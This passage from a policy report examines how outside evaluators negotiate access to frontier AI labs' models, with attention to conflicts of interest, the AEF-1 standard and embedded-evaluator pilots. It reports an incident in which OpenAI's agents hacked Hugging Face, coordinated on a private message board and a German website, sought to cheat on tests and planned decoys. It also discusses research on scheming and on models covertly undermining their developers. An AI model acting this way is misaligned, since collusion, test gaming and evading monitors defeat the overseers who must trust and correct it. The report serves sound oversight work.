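Tests are easier to trade than techniques because a group can demonstrate a private benchmark by running it and reporting the score, without handing over the questions. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* suggests that withholding evaluation data might be an especially powerful source of leverage in the short term. The leverage lasts until the lab or another evaluator writes a test that is nearly as good.

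Nardo preferred a milder version of the trade, in which a group would work with the lab on something the lab wants and ask in return for access for its whole organisation, including for projects the lab didn't commission. The group wouldn't withhold anything that already exists. If the lab refuses, the group can still decide whether the joint project is worth doing anyway. An agent could include the request in every collaboration contract it handles.

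### Trading computing capacity

Nardo also suggested that outside groups or their funders buy a data centre, perhaps for a billion dollars, and rent it only to a lab that shares its best internal models. Nardo expected this to last longer than the other ideas, though it would be expensive and hard to run. Unlike withholding safety research, withholding the data centre is a credible threat, because if the lab says no, the owner can rent the machines to someone else or run experiments on them.

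Labs have been so short of computing capacity that they have taken it from unlikely partners. In May 2026 Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Three months earlier Musk had called Anthropic "evil" (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). After the lease, Musk claimed a right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. It was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause, but a safety-minded owner might want roughly this kind of condition.

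Outside groups would have far less money to bargain with than deals like this one involve. An analyst estimated that the deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Epoch AI describes roughly $35 billion of debt to buy specialised Google chips for Anthropic's use, and about $15.2 billion more in loans for data centres. A billion dollars is about 2 per cent of those two debts combined. Most of that billion wouldn't give the funder leverage, because the lab could rent similar machines elsewhere at the market price. The lab would give access to its best internal models only to avoid the extra cost or delay of renting elsewhere, or in exchange for a discount, in which case the funder would be buying access.

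Such leverage can also expire quickly. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that the lease ran for a firm 180 days, after which it could end on 90 days' notice. A former head of Google's cloud AI business expected Anthropic to have fallback plans for three, six and twelve months. A research project that got model access through such a lease could lose that access as soon as the lab found other capacity, so the access agreement should run longer than the lease. Nardo advised owning the chips, since a supplier might break a contract for rented capacity.

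Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab, and renting the lab a data centre clearly counts as such business. A separate funder would therefore have to own the machines and negotiate for access on the evaluators' behalf. Offering computing capacity does not help if a government has forbidden the lab to share the model.

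### Competition law

Evaluators compete for labs' contracts and for a limited number of places, so an agreement not to work for a lab until it accepts common terms could raise questions under competition law. The American debate in the autumn of 2026 was about agreements among the labs themselves, but it shows that a joint safety measure can be challenged in court even if it is well intended. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

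AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to let them agree on a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. Outside groups that wanted their own exemption would be unlikely to get a more favorable response.

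Research groups may not need a single negotiator. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and he points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. One option that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors was that existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Neither discussion settles what would happen to a group of evaluators that refused to work for a lab, so a coalition planning to refuse should take legal advice before announcing anything.

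An agent that only shares costs can probably avoid the question. It can tell every client what the labs have agreed to before, draft each request separately, and leave each client free to accept or refuse the offer it receives. The clients can then no longer threaten to refuse together, but for most outside groups that threat was never very strong.

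## Conflicts of interest and the AI Evaluator Forum

Even an agent that never threatens a lab decides which requests to press, how hard to press them and whose to send first. Its clients will rarely see those decisions, because most of the work happens in conversations with lab staff. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and has its own interests. Other professions have standard remedies, but each addresses only part of the problem.

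### How a representative's interests diverge

An agent that deals with the same few labs every month needs their staff to keep answering its messages. Suppose one of its thirty clients wants a clause allowing it to publish without the lab's approval, and the lab strongly objects. If the agent wins the clause, that client gets all the benefit, but the other twenty-nine share the harm if the lab becomes slower to help. Even an agent that cared only about its clients would sometimes drop the clause, and one that also worried about its own standing with the lab would drop it more often.

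METR represents only itself, but it has described a mild version of this pressure. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies it assessed. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to future assessors and the public. A reader's comment under the report pointed to a footnote, according to which companies could leave the process silently at any time and METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. A comparison between companies might have been the most useful part for a regulator, though none of this makes the report wrong.

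The usual remedies are disclosure and the freedom to negotiate alone. The agent tells a client in writing when it drops one of the client's requests, and the client can then take that request directly to the lab. Letting clients negotiate separately weakens their joint bargaining position, but for most outside groups that is a small loss.

Funders create a different conflict, because some philanthropic money rises and falls with the value of the labs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next $40 billion a year from Coefficient Giving depended on two stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant. Redwood investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

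The conflict can matter even if a funder in that position never interferes. An agent that relies on the funder for its next grant may hesitate to quarrel publicly with a lab shortly before that lab sells shares. It may also be tougher on labs in which the funder has no stake. But a funder that pays for safety research presumably wants to hear about the dangers, and may be more patient with bad news than a commercial investor. Disclosing the funder's holdings lets clients judge the conflict for themselves. Having several funders with different holdings would help more, because the agent could keep operating if one withdrew.

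Two proposals would change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a common fund to which the labs would contribute, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first members and supplying the first money. Evaluators would then depend on the labs as a group rather than on the particular lab they were testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing an independent body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. The federation objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Either arrangement could also pay for an agent to negotiate researchers' access to models, although an agent paid from the labs' common fund would have to negotiate with its own funders.

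Clients can also want opposite things from the same lab. METR tried to avoid comparisons between companies, while the Future of Life Institute publicly grades labs against one another. An agent for both would present outside access as a help to the lab and also ask for access that might lower the lab's grade. The agent would also learn confidential information. For example, a client might find evidence that a lab has broken a safety promise, and tell the agent because it needs another month to confirm the finding. Quietly warning the lab would earn the agent goodwill that helps every other client.

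A body normally decides what to request as a group by member vote, but votes don't protect a minority. If twenty-five of thirty members mainly want cheap fine-tuning, they may vote to concede the publication rights that the other five can't work without. The body could require a larger majority for any concession on publication, and let members who lose a vote seek their own terms. Votes can't solve the problem of the broken promise, which requires a duty of confidentiality to each client and probably different staff for clients whose aims conflict.

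When a lab offers only a few places, the body also has to choose among its members. Joint testing by governments shows how uneven the result can be. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records the role of every institute in three joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three and ran models in each. Kenya had a recorded role in two. In the second of those, it built ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, and no document shows Kenya running a model in either exercise.

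Labs' reluctance can't explain much of this. Anyone can download the weights of the models used in the pilot exercise (Llama 3.1) and the multilingual tests (Mistral Large and Gemma 2), so the institutes didn't need permission. Equipment and control of the testing platform are more likely explanations. The pattern also changed between exercises. France, Korea and the EU's AI Office had no recorded model runs in the second but ran tests in the third. Adan and colleagues also caution that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement, and that official reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

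An intermediary that always put forward its best-equipped member would produce the same division of labour, and the member with the most experience of labs would keep gaining more. Published selection rules can counter this. They might reserve some places for groups that have never had one, require someone without a competing application to decide, and make the body explain its rejections. A rejected group should still be free to approach the lab directly, because the body may have misjudged the group's project.

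### A network that sets terms

The AI Evaluator Forum is the nearest existing body to a representative for evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models and builds tools for overseeing them, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the Forum as a network of third-party evaluators who work together on standards for meaningful oversight. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve member organisations and quotes the Forum's stated mission to advance the "rigor, credibility, and impact of independent AI evaluations". The members include METR, Guidelight and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a long-established civil-liberties group.

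The Forum's standard and open letter describe the conditions a good evaluation should meet, but each member has to negotiate those conditions into its own contract. The Forum is a coalition only in a limited sense, because its members haven't promised to refuse worse terms.

The Forum therefore avoids two of the conflicts above, since it has no places to distribute and no confidential deal in which it could trade one member's request for another's. But Transluce, which chairs the Forum, is itself an evaluator and could compete with other members for a lab's invitation. A common standard can also suit some evaluators better than others.

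### AEF-1

The Forum's standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The current version, dated 4 December 2025, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that an evaluator fills in for a particular evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions under four headings.

The first heading is access. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can also examine the model's internals. That minimum is below AL1, the lowest level on the scale by Charnock and colleagues. The second heading is resources, which means enough computing power to explore and repeat tests and enough time to do the work thoroughly. The third is analytic autonomy, which means the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The fourth is transparency about methods.

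Several clauses deal with independence. Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions follow, including whether a competitor of the lab owns part of the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the lab or its direct competitors.

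The Uhura benchmark, which predates the standard, shows how these clauses would apply. Masakhane, an African research community, built it to test models on science questions and truthfulness in six African languages. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using free credits from OpenAI, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team designed the test and published independently. Under AEF-1, it would have had to disclose the co-authors' jobs, and it would have struggled to meet the access requirements because it could see only the models' answers and the companies could withdraw even that access.

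AEF-1 was written for outside evaluations of companies' systems, so it fits some of these cases imperfectly. It tests whether an evaluation met the conditions, which does little for a group that can't get access. Adan and colleagues object that organisations with the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of such standards, and may have built in assumptions that fail elsewhere. The early record is consistent with that worry. The Forum lists work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adoption, and each has a staff member among AEF-1's authors. This isn't yet evidence that an evaluator that had no part in writing the standard can meet it, or that a reluctant lab will accept it.

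### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its main pledge on evaluation. Amodei wanted every leading lab to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other labs.

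Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges finds the comparison misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

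The point about authority is hard to dispute, but an evaluator without the power to stop anything can still be useful if it can tell the public what it found and whether the lab cut its access short. Whether it can do so depends on its contract, and the Forum next tried to influence those contracts.

### The open letter of 18 September

The AI Evaluator Forum published its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September. The letter welcomes calls from labs to embed outside evaluators and links to posts by five company leaders: Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories want all leading labs to embed evaluators and set out five conditions.

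| Condition | What it would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts. No lab owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings | Which business counts as significant |
| Different viewpoints | Each lab embeds several expert organisations across priority risks and lets them report disagreements, including with its own staff | Who chooses the organisations and the risks |
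| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the lab's board. Redaction follows a time-limited process and protects only a few listed interests | How long the process may take, and who settles a dispute |
| Protection from retaliation | Labs don't punish reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators can expect to keep their funding | Whether a lab has to renew an evaluator's term |
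| Access | Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and can talk to employees one to one. Customers' data is an exception | What happens if the lab ends access early |

The fifth condition is stronger than Amodei's phrase "employee-like". Many employees of a lab can't see its most sensitive systems, so a company could give an evaluator a junior engineer's access and truthfully call it "employee-like". The letter avoids this by referring to senior employees who do comparable work. The timing of the agreement still matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't narrow them once the evaluator starts investigating something worrying.

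The transparency condition may be the most valuable one for anyone negotiating a contract. OpenAI's published terms require open-ended approval, whereas the Forum would allow redaction only to protect a limited list of critical interests: intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A lab could still interpret "intellectual property" broadly, since almost everything about how it trains a model has commercial value. The word "critical" offers some protection, but the letter doesn't specify who decides what is critical.

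By Transluce's later count, more than 200 people have signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories also include Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts very rapid AI progress, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts, so it is hard to dismiss the conditions as one faction's demands. Several signatories run evaluation groups that could end up inside a lab, which gives them a professional, though not necessarily improper, interest in good terms.

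The letter is much less useful to groups that aren't evaluators. Its signatories describe embedding as a complement to other oversight and call for "additional, broader forms of access for independent researchers", but they don't set conditions for that access. The five interpretability researchers could cite this call in their request memo, but they would still have to work out their own terms.

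### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

On 28 November, Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the people and money behind the Forum. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities start organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Many of the Forum's members, though not the Center for Democracy & Technology, grew with money from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI.

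Bak-Coleman gives two examples of shared personnel. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, has worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder.

A career like Hedley's doesn't show which way someone's judgement leans, since people who leave a lab may be loyal to it or angry with it. They also know where to look for problems. Most people who understand these systems well have worked with a lab or taken money from the field's few funders, so a strict ban on past ties would leave some evaluators without qualified staff. Bak-Coleman anticipates part of this reply and argues that the issue is the structure and how it looks to outsiders. METR's own policy uses a similar test: whether a reasonable person unconnected with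 METR would trust an assessment materially less if they knew every detail of a conflict. By that test Bak-Coleman's objection has force, especially when the public can't see the evidence and must rely on the evaluator's word.

Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the only reply Bak-Coleman records. This led to the second post, on 3 December, which looks for gaps in the standard. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest. The medical journal editors' policy fills about a page, while AEF-1 has 39 references, nearly all about AI and around a third to the authors' own work. The complaint about scholarship is fair, but the gaps in the standard matter more.

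AEF-1's checklist question about employment covers only people who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the lab last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Another case is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

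Bak-Coleman's remaining employment example is more favourable to the evaluators. One person on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers about the conflict even though the checklist's narrow question didn't require it. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover job talks. Relying on that duty is risky, as Cunningham's case shows, because evaluators must decide for themselves which past ties are relevant. A checklist question about the previous four years and any current job talks would remove that discretion. Disclosure may also be too weak a remedy for job talks during an assessment, and the person should probably step aside.

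A second gap is that section 2.2 rules out control only by the lab under evaluation, so it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025 and which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't forbid the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under the stricter September letter, no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, whichever lab the evaluator assesses, though a small shareholding might still be allowed. Two American heart associations use a partial restriction for their guideline panels, letting a member with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

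Family ties are a third gap. AEF-1 deals specifically with shares held directly by a spouse or an equivalent partner. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a lab to his sister, takes money from their father's charity and then assesses the lab, and argues that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose would surely cover the sister's shares, but again the evaluator would have to volunteer the information.

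Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 can't prevent this because it covers control by the lab, not by the lab's shareholders. A question about major funders' holdings would be easy to add, and the Coefficient Giving example suggests the answer could be important, but an evaluator may not always know what its donors own.

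The most difficult criticism is that AEF-1 "cannot address future access as a lever". A checklist for a single evaluation can hardly detect an evaluator's fear that the lab won't invite it back, especially if nobody at the lab has made a threat. The letter's protection against retaliation helps when a lab cancels a contract or sues, but a lab that simply chooses another evaluator the next year can call that an ordinary decision. Adan and colleagues recommend written access terms that last several years, so that labs would at least make this decision less often. Alternatively, someone other than the lab could decide on renewal, such as the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

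An intermediary would need all of these rules too. A negotiator hoping for a job at Google DeepMind could harm thirty clients at once, and those clients would be less likely to notice than the readers of a published evaluation.

### Access and evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator working inside a lab may not produce evidence that should change an outsider's mind. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published on 24 September 2026, after the labs' pledges, raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

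A calculation with invented figures shows why the two differ. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab has a serious safety problem. If the problem exists, an evaluator would find it with probability *d*, and a finding would reach the public with probability *r*. Assume also that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the published report is clean, the chance that the problem exists anyway is (1 − *dr*)/(2 − *dr*).

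| Chance of finding a real problem | Every finding reaches the public | Half of findings reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 41 per cent | 46 per cent |

Deeper access raises *d*, while conflicts of interest, a lab's veto and fear of losing the next invitation lower *r*. If access is excellent but only half of findings are published, a clean report leaves a 35 per cent chance of a problem, not much better than the 41 per cent with poor access and full publication. An intermediary that gives up publication rights for deeper access may therefore get its client more interesting work without making the public any better informed.

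Developers can also limit the evidence an evaluator publishes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore learned METR's conclusions and roughly how much evidence it had relied on, but they couldn't check its reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

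Anthropic defends this model by arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. That is reasonable for some secrets. But the less evidence a lab lets its evaluators publish, the more the public has to trust the evaluators, and the more Bak-Coleman's questions about jobs and donors matter.

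Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that redaction is not the only problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Even an evaluator who can see everything therefore doesn't know *d* in the calculation. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, and wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards.

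If Cotra is right, an intermediary should press hardest for the right to publish data and methods, even if that means accepting shallower access. But for work that can't begin without deep access, such as reading a model's activations, it may be better to accept redaction of particular trade secrets while insisting that other researchers can inspect the test procedure.

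## What individual groups have obtained directly

Groups that negotiate their own access already have to weigh what they can see against what they can publish, and several have described the terms they accepted. The most detailed terms date from autumn 2026, but labs had made exceptions for individual outsiders before then.

### Early exceptions and "pseudo-employees"

The "Ryan" for whom Anthropic made an exception in 2024 is Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He was studying whether scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims its developers don't share, could arise fairly naturally in Claude 3 Opus. He had done almost all the work at Redwood, and employee-level access to Anthropic's models would let him simplify some experiments and add others. Anthropic took him on as a contractor. His main contacts were Carson Denison and Evan Hubinger of its alignment stress-testing team.

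Greenblatt would have preferred to work unpaid or for a token dollar, but he couldn't arrange either, so he accepted reduced pay and no shares. He didn't promise to avoid criticising the company, but he did agree to a strict confidentiality clause, which Anthropic let him publish. It covered any information not generally known that he "obtains, accesses or creates" through the work, and he needed written permission for each disclosure. Anthropic could therefore have kept Greenblatt's own results secret, but he was able to publish the project. The clause allowed him to report suspected lawbreaking confidentially to a government official or a lawyer, an exception based on American trade-secret law.

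Greenblatt hoped other labs would also try giving outsiders the access an employee has. Such an outsider avoids some of the conflicts of interest that come with a job, and the lab has less chance to use the research for its own purposes. Labs might also duplicate less of one another's safety work if more of it happened outside them. A critic replied that anyone hoping to win or renew a contract will hesitate to criticise Anthropic. Greenblatt agreed that every researcher who depends on a lab's models faces this risk, but thought that having no shares or permanent job reduced it substantially. The exchange ended there, since both were relying mostly on intuition. Anthropic's communications team had reviewed Greenblatt's message announcing the arrangement, which slightly supports the critic's point.

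Outsiders could get access to OpenAI's GPT-4 base model by sending a Slack message, but OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4 itself. Before the release, it gave access to perhaps five to ten safety researchers, who had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the programme existed. OpenAI later lifted this restriction.

Nardo's July list of ideas for closing the access gap includes turning exceptions like Greenblatt's into a regular class of "pseudo-employees", who would work for outside groups but have roughly the access of a lab's staff. This would get round several causes of the gap at once, because a pseudo-employee could use a new model as soon as the lab's own researchers do. But under a confidentiality clause like Greenblatt's, researchers can't tell their colleagues what they learned inside the lab, so if a ten-person institute has one pseudo-employee, the other nine still have to wait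 for the public release. The lab also has to find someone to work with each outsider, which was easy in Greenblatt's case because a team there supported the project.

An agent could draft a standard contract for pseudo-employees that narrows the confidentiality clause and gives them the right to publish by default. Nardo still ranked the idea in the bottom three of ten.

### Access for testing, up to the summer of 2026

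Outside groups have mostly negotiated access for testing. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work in biology and carry out cyberattacks. The outside teams used their own methods.

METR got broader access in early 2026, when it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought. METR reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR obtained access to these unreleased models without a representative, though only for a month-long pilot.

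METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review. METR published both its original review and an updated one, which lets readers see whether later exchanges changed the verdict. It recommends the original, which judges Anthropic's report as METR first received it.

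By the summer, access varied widely even among the best-known evaluators. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with OpenAI's safeguards off, while Apollo had no version of Claude Fable without the strict classifiers on AI research and development. These cases don't show that OpenAI was the more generous lab, because METR was assessing an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer, and Apollo's answer concerned a model already on sale. A METR researcher said that permanent Fable safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research, so the lack of an exemption would have mattered to an evaluator as well as to groups that wanted to use Fable as an assistant.

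### The Hugging Face investigation

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood investigated, and METR published its findings on 26 August. The agents had set up their own message board, looked for ways to cheat on tests, and planned for some of them to act as decoys if anyone noticed.

Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned the terms of that investigation in a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms, supplied data on only one week of the operation and limited other access. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks.

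Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, why it had supplied data for such a short period, and whether it had turned down any of their requests. He also asked whether the investigators had the data on the German site and the full logs of the agents' instructions for the whole operation, and what part OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had played in the work with the auditors. He requested answers by 24 September.

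The claim about the single week comes from a newspaper, and Blumenthal has a stake in it, since he used the letter to promote his own bill for mandatory audits. But his questions point to a real weakness in this kind of agreement. METR found plenty in one week of logs, which can be enough to prove that agents worked together but not to show when they started or where else they went. A group investigating an incident would do better with a contract that covers the whole incident, however long it lasts, and lets the group publish a list of the requests the lab refused. Such a list in METR's report would have answered one of Blumenthal's questions.

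### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Altman matched its pledge to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's, can observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

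Anthropic pays Accenture for this, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. However, Anthropic describes the money as investment rather than a fee, saying that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least that much in building capacity.

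Constantin reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator in that position could lose other business if it fell out with Anthropic. But Accenture has other clients, so it depends on Anthropic less than a small non-profit would.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, as an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR seems a safer choice than Accenture.

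Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. They can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team can, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the company can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish its conclusions but may have to leave out some of its reasons, as it did in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment still raised concern about how close the leading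 labs are to AI that builds better AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, OpenAI announced a plan to let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin points out that OpenAI named no partner and set no terms for access, saying only that evaluators might work in its offices when the work was most sensitive. OpenAI was talking to METR and Redwood, among others.

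That month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It said that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might cause the most harm while the lab is using it internally, months before customers see it. Much also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

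On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four groups, with a different task for each.

| Group | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | For the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and some staff | Apollo says OpenAI treats the task as "one part of one model's training" |
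| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs | The model's internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | No publication of results on internal-only models |

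A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and one on everything else. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

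Under a separate rule for conversations with staff, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, but Apollo had no access to the monitor's logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Most confidentiality agreements would allow less disclosure than this.

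Apollo agreed to these terms while saying they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. By 4 December it was complaining more openly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, but Apollo had already described its access as "scoped" in November, so the two sides may have interpreted the same scope differently.

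Either way, the complaint is serious, because Apollo set out to test four claims. Training records from one model can help test the claim that training didn't reward subversion, but they are little help with the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because testing that claim requires records of that use. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, Apollo's second report could consist largely of questions it couldn't answer, and the most useful term it negotiated would be the right to list them.

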